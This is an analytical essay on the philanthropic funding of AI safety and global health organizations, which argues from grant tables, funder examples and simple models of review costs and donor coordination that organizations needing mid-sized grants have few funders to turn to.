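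In this example, mid-sized poverty charities as a group have only a quarter of the money they need, while animal charities have three quarters at every size. Animal welfare is worse off only when the causes are compared by their totals.

According to the essay, two real causes, animal welfare and global poverty, differ in much the same way. Animal welfare has much less money, but small groups can get grants from the Animal Welfare Fund and grow until they interest larger funders, such as Coefficient Giving. In global poverty, the largest sums come from GiveWell, governments and big foundations, which often look for organizations that are already large. Charity Entrepreneurship's largest projects have been in poverty, yet more of its poverty charities than its animal charities struggled in their early years, including some poverty charities that later became large.

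Both groups of charities came from the same incubator, so if weak founders were the whole explanation, the animal charities should have struggled just as much. Poverty charities could still be more expensive to start or slower to show results, and the essay doesn't include a count of how many struggled in either group.

A large evaluator can also affect charities it never assesses. GiveWell looks for large opportunities because assessing ten charities that need $1 million each takes about ten times as long as assessing one that needs $10 million. Other donors may assume GiveWell would have funded a small charity if it were any good. They cannot easily tell whether GiveWell rejected the charity on its merits or never considered it because of its size. Donors to AI safety could make the same mistake about Coefficient Giving.

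The map should also show the number of independent funders, because ten funders with $1 million each will hold a wider range of views than one with $10 million. Animal welfare is weak in this respect. An organization can grow steadily and then find that only a few funders can support it at its new size, and that it disagrees with one of them.

The essay's estimates are informed guesses about a small community. Just over half a dozen funders and charity leaders checked them, and the author expected them to be far from perfect. The essay mentions that AI might have very few funding gaps, but only as an example of how causes can differ.

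### How US charities became large

American charities have also had to find new kinds of funders as they grew. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) looked for nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003, leaving out hospitals and colleges. They found 144, out of more than 200,000 founded in that period.

They had good financial data for 110 of these. About 90 percent got most of their money from one type of source, which on average supplied just over 90 percent of their funding. Government was the main source for 40 percent, fees for services for 33 percent, companies for 19 percent and individuals for 6 percent. Foundations were the main source for only two organizations, or 2 percent. Foster and Fine thought foundations saw their role as starting programs, and noted that foundations supplied only about 5 percent of all the money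 in the fields they studied.

The change of funder usually comes partway through an organization's growth. Small youth charities and environmental groups relied heavily on foundations but had many kinds of funders, and they added more kinds until their revenue reached about $3 million for youth services and $10 million for environmental advocacy. Above those levels, youth charities came to depend on government and environmental groups on individual donors. The American Kidney Fund, which helps patients with low incomes, never took in more than $6 million a year before the mid-1990s. A change in the law then created a need for corporate funding. The fund concentrated on raising it, and by 2004 had almost $70 million in revenue.

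These results come only from organizations that had become large, so they describe successful growth but don't show how to achieve it. A charity that relied entirely on government contracts and went bankrupt would not appear in the study. Bridgespan, the consulting group behind the study, later found 201 nonprofits founded between 1975 and 2008 that had passed $50 million, and again reported that most had concentrated on one type of funding source (Bridgespan, 2016). This confirms the pattern among large nonprofits, but the sample still excludes those that failed to grow.

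The small number of charities that grew large does not prove a funding gap either. *How to stay small?* (Whittle, 2007) compared the 144 nonprofits with *Fortune* magazine's list of the thousand largest US companies, the smallest of which had revenue of $1.5 billion. But many of those companies were founded long before 1970, and plenty of charities, such as a local youth club that does its job well on $400,000 a year, have no reason to become large.

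The study found that foundations rarely paid for growth. This is worrying for AI safety organizations because they have few paying customers or government contracts, the usual replacements for foundation money. Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood and Epoch AI show that philanthropy can support such organizations well beyond the middle range, but very few funders can make grants that large. The big charities in the study often relied on one type of source but had many separate payers within it. Youth Villages, for example, got over 90 percent of its money from state governments, spread across several departments in several states.

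### Money and management in global health

Global health now has far more money at the top than when Karnofsky wrote. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and expects about $1 billion for 2026. Most of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. In August the two organizations gave the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

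Mid-sized charities may receive little of this money. The chief executive of Fortify Health argues in *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) that a funder with limited staff and a lot of money will favour large organizations that can spend it quickly. He wants funders to set some money aside for small and medium-sized charities, even though each dollar would take more staff time to give away. He acknowledges that his own charity could benefit. Both GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have lowered their funding bars, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), but a lower bar does not help a charity they consider too small to assess.

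Some donors are trying to fill the gap. The Global Health Funding Circle, a group of donors that started in 2024, says it aims to help charities through the "valley of death". *Request for Proposals Global Health Funding Circle Fall 2025* (2025) offered $50,000 to $300,000 to organizations between one and ten years old, with priority for those with budgets of $100,000 to $3 million. The group expected to have about $2 million for the whole round, which is what Charity Entrepreneurship thinks a single charity needs over four years. The Agency Fund's *Spring 2026 Open Call* (2026) offered up to $500,000 to projects that already had at least 1,000 users. Some mid-stage funding is therefore available, though these sums are very small compared with GiveWell's.

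Ultra Philanthropy, a firm that advises wealthy donors, runs a Mid-Stage Global Health Fund that aims to bring a cost-effective health program to scale by 2029. The firm is small, with the equivalent of 1.8 employees and some contractors, and its founder, Jack Lewars, manages the fund himself. Its grants are in the six figures. After a grant to a charity called Lafiya, Lewars joined its board in December 2025. He does not plan to join another grantee's board, because a funder on a charity's board has a conflict of interest when the charity next asks for money. He now wants two second opinions before making any further grant to Lafiya.

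Lewars reads many expansion plans and thinks most of them lack management. Typically, the founders promise to reach many more people while still supervising the staff, raising the money and doing much of the other work themselves. Some plans also assume that costs per person will fall dramatically in about five years, when nobody is likely to check. He would rather see a future staff chart and a clear point at which the charity will hire a senior manager. In his experience, many charities stall because of exhausted employees, poor coordination or weak quality control, and very few fail because they hired a few senior people too early.

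Even if his diagnosis is right, money still matters. He puts the cost of a senior managing director at about $200,000 a year, which is 2 percent of a $10 million budget but would be half the budget of Charity Entrepreneurship's example charity in year three and a quarter in year five. Young charities also avoid such hires because they want to look cost-effective to donors. Poor management may therefore result partly from how donors fund mid-stage charities, and a donor who waits for a charity to hire good managers before making a grant could wait forever. A larger grant would help only if the charity spent some of it on managers and its program worked well enough to be worth expanding.

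Lewars has not seen the same weakness in the existential risk projects he reviews for clients, a category that includes AI safety. He finds that they tend to have solid finance and operations staff, and thinks one reason is that they have often been able to raise millions of dollars soon after starting. He sees only the projects that reach him, which are probably better than most at raising money, but his observation is still a reason to doubt that the experience of global health charities applies to AI safety.

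## What sizes of grant funders offer and what they actually make

In 2026, AI safety funders offered grants of almost every size, from a few hundred dollars to more than $200 million. But most offers in the middle range were for founders starting something new or researchers with a particular project. A three-year-old organization that needs $800,000 for salaries and rent may fit neither description.

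### The Long-Term Future Fund and the smallest grants

At the end of 2024, the shortage seemed to be in smaller grants. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2024) argued that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could easily miss small, new organizations (under $250,000). He thought it could also miss individuals and anyone who needed money quickly, because it was large and short of capacity. He suggested that smaller donors find promising organizations first and then pass them on to Open Philanthropy to scale up, which assumes that Open Philanthropy will fund them at that point.

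Todd also named bigger organizations that could use more money, but he attributed most of their trouble to the kind of work they did. Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. He guessed that organizations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. He formed these rough estimates while recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If they are right, a think tank with a $5 million budget would be affected as much as one with $500,000, so they are not evidence of a mid-stage gap.

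The Long-Term Future Fund, a leading source of small grants, served many of the applicants Todd was worried about. According to Manifund, it made 823 grants worth $35.5 million after it started in 2017, or about $43,000 each. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, a drop that came just after Todd wrote.

When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, one of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as starting Lightcone Commons. Some of this manager's favorite grants, which went to individuals, companies, and work close to policy, also created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Neither reason concerns the size of an applicant's budget. The manager adds that few other funders worked on AI safety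 in 2017, whereas several now make large numbers of grants.

About $2.8 million of the fund's remaining money is for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million is for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, rarely more than $300,000, and for now does not expect to make any above about $1 million. It supports individuals, new organizations, and existing organizations with new projects, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens, and that larger funders depend on someone having made such grants earlier. As of November 1, 2026, the new fund had not published any grants.

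Even in its best years, the old fund rarely gave more than $300,000, so a growing organization would have needed another funder by the time it reached the middle range. The fund's closure probably made that range harder to reach but mattered less to organizations already in it.

### What funders offer now

The table lists funders' stated grant sizes as of November 1, 2026. Most of the figures come from Manifund, but the limit for Schmidt Sciences' call on trustworthy AI comes from a directory called *Funding*, and the range for grantmaking.ai comes from *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes the program as a source of grants too small for big funders. Halcyon Futures helps start new organizations in AI safety and related fields.

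| Funder or program | Size of grant | What it pays for | Open on November 1, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | Projects, events and travel | Yes |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000–$50,000 | AI safety projects | No, closed in July |
| Foresight Institute | Typically $30,000–$100,000 | Projects in set research areas | No, closed October 31 |
| Falcon Fund, run through Manifund | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | Public project proposals | Yes |
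| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Individuals, new organizations and new projects | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact, seed grants | $20,000–$200,000 | New projects and organizations | Yes |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Public project proposals | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners, multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M | Research lasting one to two years | No, closed in August |
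| Halcyon Futures, nonprofit seed grants | Up to $3M | New nonprofits | By email only |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $5M | Technical research | No, closed May 17 |
| Macroscopic | $100,000–$15M | Work in its focus areas | By email, but it finds most grants itself |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | $200,000 to more than $200M | Mainly founders of new organizations | Yes |

Five of these rows include the $800,000 that the three-year-old organization is seeking. The two Schmidt calls have closed, and both funded research. Halcyon's grants are for new nonprofits, and Project Tailwind is mainly for founders. That leaves Macroscopic, which answers few of the proposals it receives. At $100,000, the organization would have more open programs to try, although some would also require a new project.

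The table omits funders for which Manifund gives no size range, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Longview. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that its recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Its grants can therefore be many different sizes. Lightcone Commons takes applications at any time. One applicant, the prediction market company Manifold Markets, announced that funders in the first round had together decided to give it $275,000. An established organization can apply to both, but has little idea in advance whether $800,000 is a realistic request.

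### Coefficient's call for founders

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind on September 9, 2026. It pays a bounty for successful referrals of founders and plans pitch days with other organizations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the funding on offer:

| Stage | Amount | Usual period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2M | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
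| Seed | $2M–$20M | 18–36 months | Launch and scale an organization |
| Scale | $20M–$200M or more | Not stated | Start a very large organization or expand one with a strong record |

A pre-seed grant of $200,000 over 18 months is worth about $133,000 a year, and one of $2 million over nine months is worth about $2.7 million a year. The smallest seed grant, $2 million, is worth about $667,000 a year if it has to last three years. The first two stages therefore cover the whole range from $300,000 to $2 million a year, so Project Tailwind's stated grant sizes leave no gap for a new organization.

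Applicants must propose work aimed directly at catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient is especially interested in people with strong technical skills, deep research experience or a record of building companies, nonprofits or programs. An individual can receive pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity. Seed applicants need an entity or a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money for a fee. Coefficient can generally fund work outside the United States, and it will consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies whose legal purpose includes a social benefit. It does not expect to answer every submission.

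An existing organization can propose a new team or seek scale funding to keep growing, but scale funding starts at $20 million. Founders who already have pre-seed or seed money can ask for a renewal or a larger grant whenever they are ready, perhaps after only three months. But an organization that started with another funder's money and now wants $800,000 to continue the same work has no obvious place to apply.

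An earlier call from the same funder was more favorable to such organizations. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical AI safety research, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Existing research nonprofits could apply for general support, while new ones faced a higher bar and more checks. A separate call for AI governance, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, also listed general support. The technical call closed to normal applications in April 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gives January 25, 2026 as the deadline for the governance call.

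By November 2026, Coefficient's other open calls were for training programs, events, office space and similar support for the field. The team behind them also considers general applications for other work that serves its goals. A think tank or research group might qualify, but neither is an obvious fit. Such a group could still get money if a Coefficient grantmaker took an interest in it, but it can do little to attract that interest.

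### Average grants

Funders' actual grants are a better guide to grant size than the ranges they advertise. The averages below use the totals and counts in Manifund's bulletin. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also makes grants but accepts no unsolicited requests.

| Funder and period | Total | Number of grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 to November 1, public lists only | $286.9M | 88 | $3.26M |
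| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $409.3M | 232 | $1.76M |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | $7.08M | 8 | $885,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | $63.13M | 115 | $549,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33M | 88 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10M | 27 projects | $370,000 |
| AISTOF, 2025, grants through Manifund only | $1.75M | 17 | $103,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, career transition grants | $5.65M | 95 | $59,000 |
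| Long-Term Future Fund, 2025 | $1.16M | 20 | $58,000 |
| Manifund, 2025 | $5.9M | 144 projects | $41,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | $3.5M | 1,181 | $3,000 |

Five of the averages fall between $300,000 and $2 million. That doesn't rule out a gap, because a funder's average can fall in that range even if none of its grants do. For example, a funder that makes nine grants of $50,000 and one of $9.55 million has an average grant of $1 million.

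By 2023, Coefficient's average AI safety grant was $1.7 million, but the median was only $265,000, so more than half of its grants were below the middle range. This counts against the view that large funders ignore small requests. It fits Todd's version better, since a funder can make many small grants and still miss small organizations it has never heard of.

A single grant can also change the average. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is missing from its public lists. Adding it would raise the 2026 average from $3.26 million to about $5 million without changing anything for other applicants. Coefficient reports that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so its average has probably moved further from the typical grant.

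Manifund's average is about $41,000 per project across 144 projects, but about $26,000 per grant using an earlier count of 234 grants. The difference matters because several people may fund the same project. Manifund gives some experts budgets to make their own grants, and *Where regrantors give* lists five of them who supported Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They gave $200,000, $100,000, $50,000, $10,000 and $5,000. Each grant is small, but the $365,000 total is in the middle range. Such totals are rare. Forethought's was the largest in the program's 2025 cycle, in which only four of the 146 grants reached $100,000.

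The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure includes other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 percent of the 2025 money, or about $29.4 million, went to AI. By 2023, the fund's average AI safety grant was $390,000 and its median was $216,000, a much smaller difference than at Coefficient.

Even when the fund makes a mid-sized grant, the recipient may be a large organization. In the 2024 round, according to Todd, Apollo Research received $250,000 although its budget was in the millions. The Center for AI Safety, which Todd also thought could spend more, received $1.1 million. An organization with a $1 million budget would need a grant like that to cover almost all of it, whereas a larger one can use the grant to supplement its other funding.

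### Coefficient's grants by size

Sorting individual grants by size avoids the problem with averages. The table below sorts 20 AI safety grants from 2024 and 2025, using grant lists from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures and longer descriptions of three grants on Longterm Wiki, a website that collects such records. The 20 are not a random sample, and Coefficient made 232 grants in 2025 alone, so the shares could be quite different for the full list.

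| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of the money | Grants to known repeat recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $300,000 | 5 | $0.4M | 1% | 1 |
| $300,000–$2M | 9 | $7.7M | 12% | 4 |
| Over $2M | 6 | $56.3M | 87% | 3 |

A repeat recipient here is an organization that had clearly received an earlier grant. Some of the other 12 grants may also have gone to repeat recipients, since a grant's title rarely shows whether the recipient is new. Universities are particularly hard to classify. Oxford, for example, received one grant for its AI Governance Initiative and another for replicating research on language models, and the second is hardly a renewal of the first.

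Nine of the Coefficient grants, nearly half, are in the middle range. Raising the lower limit to $500,000 would still leave seven. But most of the nine did not go to mid-stage organizations. Four paid for work at universities, including $863,143 to Princeton for a benchmark of AI research ability. A fifth, for $737,000, supported interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models.

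Three more went to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Open Philanthropy gave it $400,000 and $600,000 for general support in November 2024, then $441,613 for training and similar work in February 2025, along with a larger grant that month of about $3 million for general support. The four grants total $4.4 million over about four months. Most of them were mid-sized, but GovAI was already too large to be a mid-stage organization.

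The ninth grant is the best counterexample to a mid-stage gap. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI, which runs a research centre in London, about $1.6 million for general support, following an earlier grant in 2024 (Longterm Wiki, *London Initiative for Safe AI*). Outside the sample, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also once received $1.1 million for general support. Coefficient can therefore renew its support for an existing organization with a grant of this size, without requiring a new project, though the lists omit any similar organizations it may have refused.

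Two organizations that had already received money from Open Philanthropy later received large grants. FAR.AI received $28.7 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year, in September 2025, five months after another grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11.5 million over two years for general support, or about $5.8 million a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Because of the earlier funding, neither case shows how hard it is to get a first grant of comparable size from Open Philanthropy.

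### One organization over four years

Imagine a research group that tests ways of auditing AI models. It starts with one researcher and a part-time assistant, and grows to about 16 people in its fourth year. The table shows who might pay for each year under the conditions of November 2026:

| Year | Budget | Possible funders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | Transformative AI Fund, BlueDot Impact, Falcon Fund |
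| 2 | $450,000 | Project Tailwind or Halcyon if the group still counts as new; Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| 3 | $1M | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, Longview, Macroscopic; Coefficient if a grantmaker takes an interest |
| 4 | $2.5M | Coefficient, Longview or Macroscopic, with other funders paying part |

The first year is the easiest to plan, because the group is new and its whole budget fits inside a single grant. At least three open programs make grants of that size to new groups, though the group's application may still fail.

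In the second year, the group needs nearly four times as much. It could try to combine $200,000 from BlueDot, $150,000 from the Transformative AI Fund and $100,000 from the Falcon Fund, for a total of exactly $450,000. But all three applications would have to succeed, each at or near the top of the funder's normal range. BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund would also want to pay for something new, while much of the budget would go to researchers the group already employs.

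By the third year, the group has a track record and some staff who depend on it. A grant at the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 average would cover 55 percent of its budget, and the group would have to find the other $451,000. A foundation outside the field might pay some of that. The Packard Foundation, for example, made two 12-month grants to the Safe AI Forum, $300,000 in 2025 for international meetings of AI scientists and $150,000 in 2026 in core support for the same meetings, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. With a similar pair of grants, the audit group would have to find another $150,000 in the second year even if its budget stayed the same.

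The fourth year's budget is large enough for Coefficient's seed funding, but the group is no longer new. It might have done better to apply two years earlier and ask for more. Its budgets for years two to four add up to $3.95 million, which is well within the range of a three-year seed grant. If Coefficient had agreed, the group would have passed through the middle range without having to raise money there. Founders who can persuade a large funder early may never face the gap. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation.

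A group that starts with small grants and proves itself slowly gets no such advantage. In year three it could bring Project Tailwind a good plan for a new team. But that team would have its own salaries and work, and the group would still need $1 million for the audits it was already doing.

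## Why large funders stay large and small funds stay small

In its third year, the imaginary audit group needed $1 million, which was too much for the small funds and an awkward fit for Coefficient's open programs. This could happen even if every funder thought well of its work. Reviewing a request takes staff time whatever its size, and a small fund can put only so much of its money into one organization. Funders also pay attention to what other funders do. Some of these pressures make grants of every size scarce, while others are worst for mid-sized grants.

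### The cost of a review

Suppose a review costs a funder *c* dollars, and each dollar granted does *s* dollars more good than it would in its next-best use. A grant of size *G* is worth reviewing only if *sG* is greater than *c*, so the grant must be larger than *c/s*. If a review costs $18,000 and each dollar granted does 5 cents more good, the grant must be larger than $360,000.

These numbers are invented, but $18,000 is less extravagant than it sounds, because the main cost of a review is whatever else the grantmaker could have done with the time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2026), a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour. At a surplus of 5 cents on the dollar, each hour is worth $750, so a review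 that takes three eight-hour days costs $18,000. If the grantmaker moved $100 million, which Muehlhauser considers plausible, the same review would cost $60,000 and the floor would rise to $1.2 million.

The floor is much lower for an outstanding proposal. If the surplus is 50 cents on the dollar, the surplus on a $36,000 grant covers the cost of an $18,000 review. But the funder doesn't know the surplus until it has done the review, and some reviews end in refusal. If half do, the surplus on each grant has to cover two reviews, and the $360,000 floor becomes $720,000.

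Legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size, according to Jay K's comment on Muehlhauser's post. Grants to individuals, grants abroad and restricted grants cost more. Caleb Parikh explained the end of the Long-Term Future Fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He found that unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and over the years he began to limit himself to grants the fund's host charity could easily handle.

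A funder can also review proposals more quickly. Linch (2022) argued in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that most grants deserve little of a grantmaker's time, because clearly good and clearly bad proposals need little investigation and most borderline ones turn out to be only slightly better or worse than the bar. A four-hour review would lower the floor from $360,000 to $60,000. In August 2026, for example, Manifund counted the equivalent of one full-time person working on BlueDot's grants, and by November BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants averaging $3,000.

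The cost of reviewing applications would, by itself, make the smallest requests the hardest to fund. EA Funds notes that many institutional funders don't make $25,000 grants. If $800,000 is harder to raise than $80,000, there must be another reason.

### More money for the same staff to give away

A funder's average grant is its budget divided by the number of grants its staff can make. Imagine ten grantmakers who each make ten grants a year:

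| Yearly budget | Grants | Average grant | Grantmakers needed to keep the average at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50M | 100 | $500,000 | 10 |
| $100M | 100 | $1M | 20 |
| $300M | 100 | $3M | 60 |

Venture funds grew the same way when they raised ten times as much money without hiring many more people. If Coefficient gave away $1 billion this year in the same number of grants as in 2025, its average grant would rise from about $1.8 million to more than $4 million. A few very large grants could account for the whole increase, though.

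Coefficient received more than 1,500 applications for its 2026 grantmaking and generalist roles, according to a rejection email an applicant posted. But Muehlhauser says its AI teams routinely hire fewer people than planned, because too few candidates meet their standard and managers have little time to train anyone.

Julian Hazell spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient before he left for Astralis. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. He made the estimate in 20 minutes and has low confidence in it. If it is right and they give away $1 billion this year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. He regularly saw proposals that might have cleared Coefficient's bar get rejected or sit in a queue, mostly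 because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on work other than reviewing applications, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos. Coefficient also paused its call for AI governance proposals, partly so that staff could spend more time looking for new projects and people to run them. Muehlhauser says this search takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. As a result, existing organizations that rely on applications are likely to wait longer.

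Hazell also thinks more grantmakers would attract more money, since donors give more readily when somebody can find and check projects for them. If so, large funders can grow more easily than small ones. Coefficient already has experienced staff and advises dozens of other funders. A fund with one employee must raise more money before it can hire a second, but it may need that second employee to raise the money.

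Both men were trying to recruit grantmakers when they wrote, and neither counted the good proposals that Coefficient had missed. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Muehlhauser, named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He couldn't see why Coefficient needed more staff to find them, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives millions to such groups after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but replied that even when an organization is doing well, its use for more money may fall below Coefficient's bar, or it may want more of its money from other funders. Apollo and MATS, at least, are well past the middle range, so Alexander's examples suggest that the shortage also affects larger organizations.

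Parikh doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest obstacle to giving away billions of dollars well. He would rather improve people's ability to notice important ideas that others underrate, and to act on them. He thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time close to the work and rarely develop deep knowledge without years of experience. His fund relied largely on people who spent most of their week running organizations or doing research.

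If Hazell is right, hiring would speed up decisions and reduce the number of missed proposals, whereas Parikh's view implies that new reviewers might work faster and still overlook an unusual organization. Either problem would hurt requests of every size. Busy staff have a reason to review the largest requests first, but that puts the smallest at the greatest disadvantage.

### What a small fund can afford

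A fund that gives away $3 million a year would spend a sixth of its budget on one $500,000 grant. The same money would pay for ten grants of $50,000. Under the funding bar, the fund should still make the large grant if each dollar would do more good there than in the ten small ones.

In practice the fund has other reasons to say no. It spends about $250,000 a month, so a $500,000 request that arrives in October would use two-thirds of what is left for the year. The grantee might also fail, and if it succeeds, it will probably want another $500,000 next year, which the fund hasn't raised. A fund that limits each grantee to 10 percent of its yearly budget needs $5 million a year to make a $500,000 grant and $20 million to make one of $2 million. EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million, so a $500,000 grant would use half of it. Apart Research reports in *Why is Apart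 Research suddenly in dire need of funding* that the Long-Term Future Fund rated it highly but rejected its request because of the size.

If there were only small funds, money would simply get scarcer as requests grew. A hole in the middle appears when a large funder's floor is higher than the small funds' limit. Suppose the small funds stop at $300,000 and the large funder's reviews take three days:

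| Large funder's position | Its floor | Requests nobody will take |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of 50 cents on the dollar | $36,000 | None |
| Surplus of 5 cents | $360,000 | $300,000–$360,000 |
| Surplus of 5 cents, half of reviews end in refusal | $720,000 | $300,000–$720,000 |
| Surplus of 5 cents, each grantmaker moves $100M a year | $1.2M | $300,000–$1.2M |

In this model, good organizations don't get through the funding gap unless they are outstanding. The gap also widens if the large funder's budget grows faster than its staff while the small funds stay the same size. But one medium-sized fund with low review costs could close it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose average grant was $549,000 in its 2026 main round, already partly fills this role.

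### How many funders it takes

An applicant's chances also depend on how many funders will consider it. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund accepted 263 of 878 applications, or 30 percent, from March 2022 to March 2023. If each funder independently had a 30 percent chance of saying yes, the chance of at least one yes from *n* funders would be 1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>. Funders may instead copy one another. In the third column below, there is a 50 percent chance that all of them follow the first funder's answer, and otherwise they decide independently.

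| Funders | At least one yes, independent | At least one yes, copying half the time | At least one yes, always copying | At least two yeses, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| 6 | 88% | 59% | 30% | 58% |

If funders always copy each other's decisions, applying to six gives an applicant no better chance than applying to one. A 30 percent chance at each funder may also be too high. JamesÖz (2026), in *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, has heard of open calls that reject as many as 90 to 95 percent of applicants. With a 10 percent chance at each of six independent funders, the applicant would have only a 47 percent chance of getting at least one grant.

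Having few funders makes money scarce for organizations of any size, but needing several funders at once is more of a problem for mid-sized ones. A $100,000 project can go ahead with one grant from a small fund, and a $10 million organization may get most of its money from one decision at Coefficient. The audit group might need two grants of $500,000, and with three independent funders its chance of getting both is 22 percent. If the funders always copied one another, that chance would rise to 30 percent, because one yes would mean a yes from all three.

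An organization can benefit when one funder follows another's decision to support it. Manifund believes that early public comments from two of its regrantors helped Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Copying another funder's refusal can also be sensible. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* warns new grantmakers about the winner's curse, in which the funder who says yes is often the one who overestimated the project most. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) likewise cautions that other funders may have had good reasons to pass. Suppose half of all applicants are good, and each funder accepts 60 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. The chance that an applicant is good falls from 50 to 33 percent after one refusal, and to 20 percent after a second, independent refusal.

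But if one funder refused because $1 million was too much and another because it was too little, the chance is still 50 percent. A third funder may not know why they refused. Linch says it is rarely worth a grantmaker's time to give rejected applicants detailed feedback, so applicants often can't explain the refusals either. The third funder can then mistake a refusal over size for a judgment of quality. This hurts mid-sized requests most if, as in the model of floors and limits, they are the ones funders turn down because of their size. Larks, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had left particular applicants with a funding gap.

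### When each funder waits for the others

Funders who agree that an organization is excellent can still leave it without money. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each pay a charity's whole shortfall if necessary. A donor who learns that the other plans to pay can keep their own money for something else, so both have a reason to hide their intentions and wait.

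Suppose the audit group needs $500,000 and Alice and Bob each have exactly that much. Alice values the group's work at 10, her second-choice charity at 6 and Bob's at 2. Bob's preferences mirror hers.

| What happens | Value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Bob pays for the audit group, Alice funds her next choice | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Each pays half and gives the rest to their next choice | 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 |
| Alice pays for the audit group, Bob funds his next choice | 10 + 2 = 12 |
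| Both leave the audit group to the other | 6 + 2 = 8 |

Alice and Bob each do best if the other funds the audit group. If both hold out and spend their money elsewhere, both get their worst result, a risk that Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* also points out. The audit group then gets no money from either of them, even though both rank it first.

GiveWell faced a milder version of this problem in 2014. A donor told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million in total, so it would normally have recommended that other donors give $1 million less. If the donor had waited until the end of the season to tell GiveWell, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two, so that the donor would not regret being honest.

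GiveWell's ideal solution was for donors to be honest with each other and split the cost. For a time, Good Ventures paid only half of a charity's shortfall to leave room for others, according to *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*. In 2016 it switched to a budget that didn't depend on its top charities' shortfalls, according to a later note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015).

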